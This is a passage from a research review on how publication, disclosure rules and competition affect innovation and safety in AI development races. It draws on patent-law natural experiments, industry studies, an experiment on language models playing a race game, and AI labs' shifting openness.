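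The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. When a player had just taken a risk, the estimate instead linked being ahead to slightly more risk-taking. Risk-takers move faster, so they are more likely to be in front, which could hide a real effect of falling behind.

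If followers take more risks because they are behind, publication that keeps them close could make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the reverse, with safety at its lowest when two teams know they are level. This game can't settle the disagreement, because its rules give a follower little to lose by taking risks. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who takes risks and still loses keeps all the round payments. A setback also harms only the player who suffers it.

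The finding that players copied each other may matter more for what developers reveal. Players saw each other's choices after every round, and they were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's argument that rivals can hold back if each quickly sees what the other does. But players also copied risky choices, so a developer that publicly shortens its safety testing could lead others to do the same.

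### Language models as players

A large race experiment with people is expensive, but researchers could run thousands of races cheaply with language models if the models behaved like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by having seven models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

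Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% to 83%. For each group, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the next choice from five facts about the race, and measured how much the predictions depended on each one. The table covers three of the five facts.

| Players | Unsafe choices | Reliance on rival's last choice | Reliance on distance between players | Reliance on maximum risk |
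|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

GPT-5.4-nano took risks about as often as people did, but its rival's last choice did little to predict its next one. Claude Sonnet 5 took far fewer risks than people, but its rival's last choice did help predict its next one, as it did for people. The reliance figures show which facts helped predict a choice, not what caused it, and people's choices remained hard to predict even with all five facts.

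People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among people, while two patterns covered nearly all the play of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This matters in a race because one unusually reckless competitor can change what everyone else does, and a simulation with near-identical players would not show that effect.

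Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The results of a simulated AI race may therefore reflect the choice of model and the wording of its instructions more than the effects of competition.

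Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bears on whether new entrants make everyone less careful. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added. But adding players also changed the payments in each round, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

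### From small contests to AI companies

Compute is the most important thing these experiments leave out about the gap between leader and follower. Boudreau and Lakhani's contestants wrote programs for an ordinary computer, so anyone who copied the best program could match it without buying chips. Contestants also got complete, working code and its score, which is closer to an open-recipe release than to a paper or a set of weights. The contest results therefore probably overstate how much most AI publications help strong followers catch up.

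Because the stakes in these experiments are low, competitors probably give up more easily than AI companies would. A programmer who loses interest in a $500 prize can simply stop, whereas a company can't easily walk away from its data-centre contracts. The effect of higher stakes on caution is harder to guess, because a company has much more to lose from an accident than a player with a few pounds at risk, but also much more to gain from winning.

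The contest lasted two weeks, which is long enough for people to work fewer hours but too short for a company to cancel a data centre or move its researchers to other projects because rivals keep copying its results. The results could therefore understate how much copying weakens incentives in the long run. The contest also ended too soon to show whether a group that had settled on one approach would get stuck.

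The participants were individuals deciding alone, with no investors pressing them to hurry and no safety staff or regulators to slow them down. Averages over hundreds of people are also a poor guide to a race among a few companies, because the pace of that race may depend on a single company.

Finally, the contest had no free riders of the kind that worry AI developers. Everyone in the sharing group had to reveal each program they submitted for scoring, and half the prize money went to people whose code others had used. An AI developer that publishes gets no such payment, and its rivals can keep their own work secret. None of these experiments tested one-sided sharing, for which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts higher total research spending.

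## What happened when rules forced knowledge into the open or kept it secret

Companies' reasons for publishing make its effects hard to measure. Mladenovic and colleagues' model, for example, predicts that weaker developers open their models while leaders stay closed, so comparing open companies with closed ones would partly mean comparing weak companies with strong ones. A new law that forces companies to publish, or to stop publishing, creates a natural experiment that avoids this problem. Suppose other inventors' use of the inventions affected by the law grows by 20%, while their use of similar, unaffected inventions grows by 5%. The law probably explains the 15-point difference, as long as nothing else changed for only one group.

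Most studies of disclosure and secrecy rules measure only how fast a whole field advanced, because patent records show who built on an invention but not who was ahead or how much anyone spent.

### Seeing rivals' patents sooner

In return for a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention publicly. Until 2000, the US patent office published this description only when it granted the patent, which took more than three years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 requires the office to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000, so rivals see them one to two years sooner on average. Inventors can opt out if they don't seek protection in other countries, but fewer than one in ten successful applicants opted out in the first three years. More than two dozen Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the US Senate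 because they expected it to harm small inventors and slow the flow of new inventions.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US patents, from applications filed between 1998 and 2003, with their owners' European applications for the same inventions. The European Patent Office already published applications after 18 months, so the Act changed when the American version became public but not the European one. Patents cite earlier patents that they build on, so citations are a rough measure of how far knowledge has spread. After the Act, US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, relative to their European counterparts. The gain was 5.7% over five years, and over three years citations fell.

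The wait for a patent's first few citations also fell, by 25% to 29%, though part of that drop follows automatically from earlier publication. These estimates may be too low because the European office was already publishing the same inventions, so they measure only what American publication added. When Hegde and colleagues replaced the European twins with Japanese ones, which most foreign inventors can't read, the wait for the first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins in the same type of analysis.

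Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared patents filed shortly before the Act took effect with patents filed shortly after. Each year of earlier publication raised citations by 12%. The share of citations from closely related technologies rose slightly and the geographical distance between inventors hardly changed, so the knowledge didn't spread much further than before. Citations grew twice as much in patents handled by specialist attorney firms, which are skilled at searching the patent literature. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since the people who gained most were already equipped to find and understand the new information.

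If companies had been repeating each other's work without knowing it, earlier publication should also have made the most similar inventions less alike. Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent overlapped with patents that other companies filed in the same field between 19 and 36 months later. Overlap fell by about 2% among the closest pairs and rose by 12% among typical pairs. Inventors seem to have avoided repeating a rival's invention while borrowing more from it. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, by Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), measured duplication by how often an earlier patent application blocks a later one, and also found less of it in both the United States and Europe.

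Monthly patent applications in the United States also rose by about 12% relative to Europe. But this overstates how much faster technology advanced, because the average patent seems to have become a smaller advance. After the Act, owners renewed fewer of their patents, and new patents drew on a narrower range of earlier work. Those two findings come from a before-and-after comparison without the European twins, so the end of the dot-com boom could have contributed to them.

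*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) found that local patenting increased after patent libraries opened around the United States before the internet. Patent rights were the same nationwide, but inventors near a library could read patents more easily, which suggests that access to the text was useful. Some scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents. According to a Cato Institute research brief, they argue that applicants reveal as little as possible, and that inventors avoid reading patents because knowingly infringing one carries greater legal risk. The study compares places rather than competitors, so it is evidence about how fast a field moves, not about who is ahead.

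### More research or less?

The Act's effect on research spending is less certain, because two careful studies found opposite results.

Hegde and colleagues compared fields in which the patent office was slow with fields in which it was much faster. Before the Act, it took an average of 48 months to grant a patent on transmitting digital information, but only 19 months for one on artificial flowers, wigs and masks. The Act therefore made far more difference to companies in digital communications. Among listed American companies, those in fields that stood to lose about 16 more months of secrecy raised their research spending by about 4% relative to the others. The researchers calculated that a government would have to raise a research tax credit from 20% to at least 26% to get the same effect. Their results for research as a share of sales were less stable and depended on which companies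 they included.

*Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) studied companies that had applied for patents in at least three of the five years before the Act. Some had usually kept their inventions secret for more than 18 months after filing. Others had not, often because they also filed in countries that published sooner. After the Act, the companies that lost secrecy cut their research spending as a share of assets by 10% to 13% relative to the others. The cut was largest among companies whose patents had stayed secret longest.

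Valentine's average result is fragile. It disappears if research is measured against sales instead of assets, and it loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for each industry's good and bad years. The loss of significance is a concern because the Act took effect just as the dot-com boom was ending. But Valentine found similar results with European companies as the comparison group, and after leaving out the high-tech firms that the crash probably hit hardest.

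Both studies could still be right, because a company can gain from reading its rivals' patents sooner and lose when rivals read its own sooner. *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* (Kim, 2019) found evidence of both effects after the Act. Kim and Valentine (2021) compared how long each company's patents had stayed secret with the average for its industry. Innovation rose at companies whose rivals had more to reveal and fell at companies that had more to reveal themselves.

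Studies of the same law can reach opposite findings. Suppose a company does 8% more research when it can read its rivals' patents sooner, and 5% less when they can read its patents sooner.

| Company | Effect of reading rivals sooner | Effect of being read sooner | Change in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a slow field, with patents that used to stay secret | +8% | −5% | +3% |
| In a slow field, with patents that were already public early | +8% | 0 | +8% |
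| In a fast field, where the Act changed little | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hegde and colleagues compared slow fields with fast ones, and in this example they would find an increase. Valentine compared companies by how long their own patents had stayed secret. Within the slow field, that comparison shows a fall of 5 points, even though every company there does more research than before. Hegde and colleagues' method is therefore the better guide to an industry's total spending, and Valentine's to what happens to a company when its own secrets become public. Valentine also compared companies across fields, so this difference in method probably explains only part of the disagreement.

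Valentine's evidence on company size is firmer, because it holds up when the average effect does not. The largest quarter of companies didn't cut their research, and their market share rose by 2.7%. Smaller companies cut their research, got fewer patents for each dollar they spent on it, and lost market share. Other inventors also cited their patents less. The Nobel laureates had expected something like this. Large companies aren't always technological leaders, but if size is a fair guide, the Act widened the gap between leaders and other companies. Large companies may have had more people who could read what everyone else was now publishing, and more money to act on it.

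Kim found that companies with the most to lose also rewrote their patent applications to hide information that rivals could exploit commercially.

### Opening designs that few companies had patented

Most inventions never get a patent, and companies protect them by keeping them secret or by being first to market. In a 1994 survey, American makers of communications equipment said patents were effective in protecting 26% of their products, compared with 47% for secrecy and 66% for being first to market. AI developers also rely mainly on secrecy and being first, so the effects of rules that expose unpatented work are especially relevant to them.

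*Government Transparency Affects Innovation* (2025) examines a change in disclosure at the US Federal Communications Commission, which has to approve any device that might interfere with radio signals. Manufacturers send the commission photographs, parts lists and circuit diagrams. Until 1998, outsiders had to request these documents individually. That year, the commission began putting them online for each newly approved product.

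For each product that was the first to use a particular combination of radio frequencies, the study counts how many later products used the same combination within five years. In October 1998, for example, Control Chief registered a remote control for cranes that used a new frequency range. Over the next five years, other companies launched three products in that range and Control Chief launched one. Control Chief already knew its own design, so the website could help only the other companies. A company's own later products can therefore serve as the comparison group for its rivals' products.

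For new technologies introduced in the four years after the change, rivals launched almost four times as many follow-on products as they otherwise would have. Over ten years, they launched about twice as many. Newcomers and established companies both launched more, and many of the new products were of a different type from the original, so rivals weren't only copying. The original companies didn't launch fewer products of their own, although there is some sign that fewer of them survived.

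Followers clearly gained, and foreign ones gained most. When an American company had introduced the technology, follow-on products from other American companies rose by 48%, and those from countries that had joined the World Trade Organization early rose by 80%. The increase was far larger among companies in China and Taiwan. Both joined the organisation a few years after the website opened, which made it easier for them to sell in the United States, so the website doesn't explain the whole increase. Excluding China and Taiwan from the analysis leaves a smaller effect. American companies also benefited from foreign designs, because anyone who wanted to sell a wireless device in the United States had to submit the same documents.

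The commission let manufacturers keep some documents confidential if they contained trade secrets. The share of applications asking for this rose from 9% in 1993 to 71% by 2003. The rise began before the website opened, so the website wasn't its only cause. As more companies used the exemption, the benefit to rivals faded. A rule that makes companies publish may therefore help rivals for a few years, until companies learn to reveal less. The study counts products but doesn't measure research spending or how much each product improved on the last.

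### Free use of Bell's patents

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment. In 1956, it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. The patents were already public, so other companies gained permission to use Bell's inventions rather than new information about them.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies. After the settlement, follow-on invention based on Bell's patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. The paper's final version (2020) reports that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications.

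Bell's own market was therefore an exception, probably because Bell still owned the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from its own factories. Rivals could use Bell's inventions for free but had hardly anyone to sell to. Small companies did well in markets where Bell didn't compete, but there is no sign that they gained on Bell where it was strongest. Open weights could have a similar effect if a leading AI developer's advantage comes from its chips or customers.

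The settlement gave free use only of patents that Bell already had, so it resembles the single unexpected release that makes competitors work harder in the step-by-step model. The 17% rise in follow-on inventions is consistent with competitors working harder, but it doesn't show that they did. A company can produce more inventions without spending more if it no longer has to pay for a licence or invent around someone else's patent.

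### Knowledge that stayed secret

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their work secret. It lifted nearly all of these orders when the war ended. Gross (2023) found that the secrecy significantly reduced follow-on invention, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2024) found a similar fall for inventions that the government kept secret during the Cold War.

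These results match those from the 1999 Act, which increased disclosure instead of restricting it. But secrecy orders also delayed the patents themselves and kept inventors from discussing their inventions, which made it harder to sell them or find partners to develop them. Some of the lost follow-on work may have resulted from these obstacles rather than from other inventors being unable to read the patents. The studies also measure only how much the field advanced. The government issued the orders to keep technology from its enemies, and later patents can't show whether it succeeded.

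The race to sequence the human genome lets us compare open and restricted knowledge within a single field. A publicly funded project put its data online every day for anyone to use. Its private competitor, Celera, let academics look at its sequences but required companies to negotiate a licence before using them in products. Celera's restrictions on each gene lasted two years at most, because they no longer mattered once the public project had sequenced that gene too.

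Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held with genes that were always public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and its genes still lagged after the restrictions ended. The public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first, leaving Celera with genes that would have drawn less research anyway. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that work on them picked up once they became public.

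The result concerns what other people did with the genes, not the race between the two sequencers. In that race, Celera could use the public project's data while restricting its own, a one-sided form of sharing that the experiments with programmers and students never tested. The public project published everything and still sped up, bringing its target date forward by two years after Celera entered in 1998. Celera's arrival prompted this, rather than the publication policy. The public project was also competing to keep the genome free for everyone, a reason few AI developers would give.

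### Permission to read and permission to use

Rivals can benefit from a leader's work only if they know about it and are free to use it. In each of these cases, rules changed one or both of those conditions.

| | Could rivals learn more? | Could they use more without paying? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 Act | Yes, and sooner | No, if the inventor got a patent |
| Wireless database | Yes | Yes, if the design had no patent |
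| Bell settlement | No, the patents were already public | Yes |
| End of Celera's restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Published AI method | Yes | Usually |
| Open weights | They get a working model, but seldom the recipe | Usually, within the terms of the licence |

Under the 1999 Act, a rival could read about an invention after 18 months but couldn't sell it without permission. The Act also let inventors claim royalties for the time between publication and the grant of the patent. Hegde and colleagues expected that without this protection, rivals would have been more likely to replace the inventor's product, and some inventors would have preferred to wait. The 4% rise in research spending they found therefore comes from a setting where the leader lost little by publishing. An AI developer that publishes a training method gives rivals both the knowledge and the freedom to use it, so there is less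 reason to expect its own research to increase.

The wireless database is a closer match for AI, and it shows followers gaining quickly, especially abroad. But that study has no data on research spending, so the best evidence on whether publication makes competitors spend more comes from patents, where conditions are least like those in AI.

Other differences suggest that publication would matter more in AI. Nobody risks a lawsuit by reading a machine-learning paper, and working code is easier to use than a patent drafted by lawyers. Hegde and colleagues also found that research spending rose most in industries where each generation of technology quickly follows the last, which is true of AI.

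The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a similar law requiring developers to publish AI methods after 18 months would mostly reveal things close rivals had already worked out. It might still help companies much further behind. Publication would have to come within weeks or a few months to affect the gap at the frontier.

The Act also applied to almost everyone who sought a patent, so each company gave up some secrecy but could read what the others were doing. This is closer to the binding agreement to publish in the patent-race models than to one developer's decision to release a model. A developer that publishes alone reveals its work without learning any more about its rivals' work. It is more like the companies in Valentine's study whose own secrets came out, and those companies cut their research. Its rivals get the benefit that Kim found, so they have reason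 to do more research.

None of these studies measured whether companies that learned of a close rival cut short their testing to launch first.

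## Studies of racing and spillovers in drugs, disk drives, chips and science

Patent-race models assume that companies change their research in response to what their rivals do. If real companies mostly ignore each other, publication might narrow the gap between them without making anyone work harder. Economists have looked for these responses in industries with good records of how much companies spent, how good their products were and which companies led.

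### Do companies react to their rivals?

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, studied internal data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies. Once they allowed for scientific advances that made a whole field more promising, they found only a weak link between one company's spending and another's. This was despite an apparent incentive to race, since the first company to patent a medicine can stop others from selling it.

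Without that adjustment, a shared opportunity can look like a race. If biologists discover a new cause of heart disease, ten companies may all start work on heart drugs in the same year, even if none of them knows about the others. A shared opportunity could also make AI developers' spending rise together. Cockburn and Henderson found that companies were more productive when their rivals' research went well, which suggests that they learned from each other. Unlike in a winner-take-all model, a rival's success need not end the race, because several companies can patent different drugs for the same disease.

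Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk-drive makers behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This contradicts Grossman and Shapiro's model, in which the leader always works harder. A simple explanation is that the leader gains less from a new drive because it replaces a more profitable one. Suppose a new drive would earn $8 billion. A leader already earning $5 billion from its current drive would gain $3 billion, while a follower earning $1 billion would gain $7 billion. The pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own computers and when many new companies were entering the market.

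Lerner measured improvements, which don't necessarily reflect effort, since a follower may improve faster just because copying is easier than inventing. Either way, followers in this industry tended to close the gap, whereas in many patent-race models they fall further behind or quit.

### Intel, AMD and the value of a lead

The personal-computer processor industry probably resembles frontier AI more closely than the other industries here. From 1993 to 2004, Intel and AMD sold 95% of these processors. Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research and AMD spent 20%, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. Buyers could compare chips on benchmarks. AMD caught up with Intel in 2000 after years behind. The companies also licensed much of their technology to each other, which helped whichever company was behind.

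In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Goettler and Gordon used twelve years of data to estimate how much buyers cared about speed and price, and how much research each company needed for a given chance of improving its best chip. They then calculated what would have happened under other conditions, such as if AMD had never existed.

They found that without AMD, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster and charged about 50% more. Processors last for years, so Intel had to make new ones good enough to persuade people to replace the ones they had. As a monopolist, it could have charged more for each upgrade, which would have given it more reason to invest. Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because the higher prices outweighed the faster progress.

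This result may not carry over to AI. Goettler and Gordon found that it would reverse if enough new customers entered the market, because a company without rivals could sell to them without improving its product much. The AI market is growing fast, and developers mostly sell access by the month or by use, so they depend less on persuading owners of an old product to upgrade. Competition is therefore more likely to speed up progress in AI than it was in processors.

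Their calculations about knowledge spillovers are more directly relevant to publication. In their model, a spillover makes research more productive for the company that is behind. They varied the strength of the spillover for two companies that were both as capable as Intel.

| | Chance per quarter that the best chip improves by a step (about 20%) | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 60% | $830 million |
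| Intel alone | 62% | $1,672 million |
| Two equal companies, estimated spillover | 50% | $652 million |
| Two equal companies, 40% of that spillover | 69% | Not reported |
| Two equal companies, no spillover | 44% | $486 million |

With no spillover, the two companies compete hard at first. Eventually one gets so far ahead that the other stops doing research, and the leader then reduces its own effort. With the full spillover, they take turns in the lead, so falling behind does little harm and neither tries as hard to stay in front. As in the step-by-step model, progress is fastest between these extremes, when the follower can keep up but a lead is still worth having.

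Spillovers also make the leader ease off as its rival approaches, because it can expect to regain any lead it loses, whereas without them it works harder. Being ahead is worth about $75 billion more than being behind with spillovers, and over $300 billion more without them. If AI developers expect to keep learning from each other, a close follower may therefore alarm the leader less than it would in patent-race models. But these results are calculations from a model fitted to one industry, and nobody has observed Intel and AMD competing without spillovers.

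### Competition and patenting

Moderate competition may also encourage innovation the most. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested this in a 2005 paper using data on 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. They treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Patenting was highest in industries with intermediate competition, so the relationship was an inverted U.

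Their step-by-step model offers an explanation. In it, more competition makes companies that are level try harder and companies that are behind try less hard. Companies are often level when competition is weak, but one is usually behind when competition is strong.

Later studies have found different patterns. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between the two among American manufacturers. *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (Correa, 2012) reanalysed the British data and found a positive relationship before the early 1980s and none afterwards. Goettler and Gordon showed that part of the explanation fails for durable goods, because in their model stronger competition makes both followers and companies level with their rivals do more research.

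The inverted U is therefore a weak basis for predictions about AI. Even if it held everywhere, we would need to know which side of the peak AI is on. And these studies measured competition for customers, which publication affects only indirectly.

### Learning from rivals and losing customers to them

To separate knowledge spillovers from business stealing, Bloom and colleagues measured how close companies were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold.

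Bloom and colleagues measured how close two companies are in technology by comparing the mix of fields in which each held patents. Two companies with the same mix score 1, and two with no fields in common score 0. Suppose a chip company has 60% of its patents in chip design and 40% in software, while an AI company has 20% and 80%. They score 0.74 by the standard formula. Bloom and colleagues also developed a version that gives partial credit for related fields. They measured closeness in products the same way, using each company's sales in different industries. If the chip company sells only chips and the AI company sells none, they score 0.

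For each company, they then calculated two totals of other companies' research, one giving more weight to companies with similar technology and the other to companies with similar products. Research by companies with similar technology raised a company's market value, while research by those with similar products lowered it. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returned about 21 cents a year to the company that spent it and 55 cents to society. Small companies' research had lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches where fewer others could use it. An earlier version of the study by Bloom and colleagues also found both effects on market value in three high-tech sectors.

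These averages include many companies that can learn from each other without competing for customers. Frontier AI developers use similar technology and sell similar products, so when one developer does research, the others can learn from it but can also lose customers to that developer. The social return may still be high, but a leading developer has more to lose from sharing than a typical company in the study.

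Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, looked more closely at what happens when rivals use a company's published work. They collected about 800,000 scientific papers by 3,807 American companies from 1980 to 2015 and counted how often patents cited the papers. They took citations from a company's own patents as evidence that it was using its research, and gave more weight to citations from other companies' patents if those companies sold similar products.

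Companies published more when they used their own research and less when rivals used it. In a 2020 manuscript, Arora and colleagues estimated that each extra citation by a rival was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and each extra citation by the company's own patents with about 0.3 more. A company could therefore tolerate rivals using its work if it made enough use of that work itself. Papers that a company cited in its own patents also received more citations from other companies' patents, an average of 1.1 compared with 0.1 for its other papers, so it would be hard for a company to publish only research that was useful to itself but not to rivals.

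The estimates don't prove that rivals' use of a company's research caused it to publish less, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that they do. A field may become more promising for everyone at once, which would affect both a company's papers and its rivals' patents. To reduce this problem, they used changes in tax credits that made research cheaper for rivals, and the negative relationship became stronger. They also measured research by counting papers, so a fall could mean that a company did less research or that it kept more of it secret, a distinction that matters for AI.

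Bloom and colleagues found that a company's market value tended to be higher when companies with similar technology did more research, but Arora and colleagues found that it tended to be lower. When Arora and colleagues separated papers from patents, a company's value tended to be higher when its rivals published more papers and lower when they had more patents. That makes sense if companies can freely use what others publish but not what they patent. Companies also published about 1.3% more when their rivals published 10% more, though both may have been responding to the same opportunities.

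According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents in 1990 were as likely to cite a company's own research as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's. If companies do less research when rivals use it, this change may help explain why their R&D has shifted from research toward product development.

### News of a failed project

AI developers often announce successes but seldom explain which expensive experiments failed. In drug development, rivals usually learn of failures quickly. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how companies responded to this news between 1997 and 2014. The study covered projects in phase II trials, typically the first major test of whether a drug works.

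A rival's failure could encourage a company by reducing competition, or discourage it by suggesting that its own drug would also fail. Krieger compared projects before and after such news, grouping them by whether they targeted the same disease or used the same technology as the failed project.

| Project that failed | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
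| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

Companies therefore reacted mainly to what they learned about the technology from a failure. After a failure with a different technology, they were more likely to continue only when they had few competitors. Some projects with the same technology might have failed at about the same time anyway, but Krieger found similar results for projects less likely to have ended for that reason.

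By a rough calculation, learning from rivals' failures saved 1,683 project-quarters of phase II trials and let companies redirect more than $2 billion. Publishing failures can reduce spending on approaches that don't work and free money for better ideas, which could speed up progress at the frontier while making one part of the race less intense. But the results also suggest that companies are more willing to try risky projects when several rivals are testing the same technology, because they expect to learn from those rivals. More disclosure could lead more companies to start work on the same approach, even if they abandon it sooner when it fails.

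### Faster and poorer work

Structural biology provides some of the best evidence on whether competitors become less careful. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which also records how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to compare proteins that many scientists would want to study with less popular ones. To tell the two groups apart, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it.

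Proteins near the top of this ranking were about 60% more likely than those near the bottom to have two teams working on them at the same time. Scientists also finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations worse on an index of three quality measures.

Popular proteins might be harder to solve well, though adjusting for their size and complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also compared most scientists with publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to fear that someone else would publish first. Their work was also worse on popular proteins than on less popular ones, but the gap was smaller than for most scientists, and they didn't finish the popular ones sooner.

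| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Popular and less popular proteins, most scientists | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, beyond any difference in the mapping groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is very likely or very unlikely | 6 months faster | 3.4% lower on a checklist |

The survey asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Hill and Stein randomly told some of them that another team was almost certainly working on it, and the others that this was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and to do slightly fewer checks. A larger survey found similar responses in most of the other sciences it covered. People may not do what they say in a survey, but because the assignment was random, the project's popularity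 or difficulty can't explain the difference.

Structures that turned out to be in a race took less time than others but were hardly any worse, a result that fits less well. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they expect, not the ones that later appear. The survey supports the idea that these expectations can be far off. Biologists guessed that even a less important project had a 57% chance of another team doing very similar work, whereas only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race. The definitions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but scientists may be rushing to beat rivals who don't exist. In that case, publishing who is working on what could let many of them slow down, though it would alarm those who did have a rival.

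Even a small prize for coming first can make people hurry. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. If AI developers expect to lose much more by coming second, they could have a stronger incentive to cut testing short.

Other scientists later repaired most of the damage in structural biology by solving the same proteins again. This was wasteful, because a new experiment costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. An AI developer can also correct some mistakes after release, but it can't recall open weights or undo harm a rushed model has already caused.

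### Competitors that shared for decades

In nineteenth-century Britain, some competing companies shared their designs for decades although no law required it. *Collective Invention* (Allen, 1983) describes ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, they saved fuel by increasing the height of their blast furnaces from about 50 to 80 feet and the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F. A company would build a furnace a little taller or hotter than existing ones and share how it performed, and the next company to build one would use the results.

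Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, described a similar practice in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines used steam engines to pump out water. Coal was expensive there, and until 1800 mine owners also had to pay to use James Watt's patented engine. In 1811, mine managers started a monthly report detailing each participating engine and how much water it raised per bushel of coal. Engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them. By the 1840s, average fuel efficiency had roughly tripled.

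Neither case shows how fast the technology would have improved under secrecy, but both suggest why competitors might keep sharing. No single Cornish mine could influence the price of its metal, so it lost no customers when a neighbour saved coal. Many investors also owned shares in several mines and gained from improvements at any of them. In Bloom and colleagues' terms, the mines could learn from each other's technology with almost no business stealing.

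Cleveland's ironmakers did compete for customers, but some owned local deposits of iron ore, which became more valuable as the district became more efficient. Designs would also have been hard to keep secret, because so many people worked on the furnaces. Engineers in both places had a personal reason to share, since a successful design improved their reputation. And a company that needed a new furnace or engine anyway could try a slightly different design for little extra money.

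AI developers have some of the same reasons to share. Researchers want recognition and often change employers, so ideas are hard to keep secret. But the leading developers sell similar services to the same customers, and they spend heavily on experiments that don't lead directly to a product. A company that earns most of its money from chips or cloud computing is more like an ironmaker that owned ore, because better models from any developer increase demand for what it sells. It could have good reason to keep publishing even after companies that depend on selling access to their models stop.

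## What AI developers have published, and how soon followers catch up

The leading AI developers once published most of their methods but now publish far fewer. Over the same period, several companies trailing them began releasing trained models for free.

### From the transformer to Kimi K3

In June 2017, a team at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current large language models. The paper described the method in full, and the team put its training code online. A year later OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, built its first GPT model on the transformer. By 2020 its GPT-3 was well ahead of any language model Google had released. This is probably the clearest case in AI of a published method helping a follower overtake the company that published it. But the transformer combined ideas that were already public,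 so another laboratory might soon have found something similar.

OpenAI became more secretive as its models improved. It published GPT-3's method but kept the weights and sold access to the model. OpenAI said in its announcement that sales would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The technical report gave benchmark scores but not the model's size, training data or computing power, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons favoured secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

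Meta, by contrast, offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone soon leaked them. In July it let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing one for free wouldn't reduce its income, and that it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. He also argued that in such a competitive field, releasing one model gives away little advantage. Meta had little lead to lose, since the largest Llama 2 model scored 113 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4 had scored 126 four months earlier.

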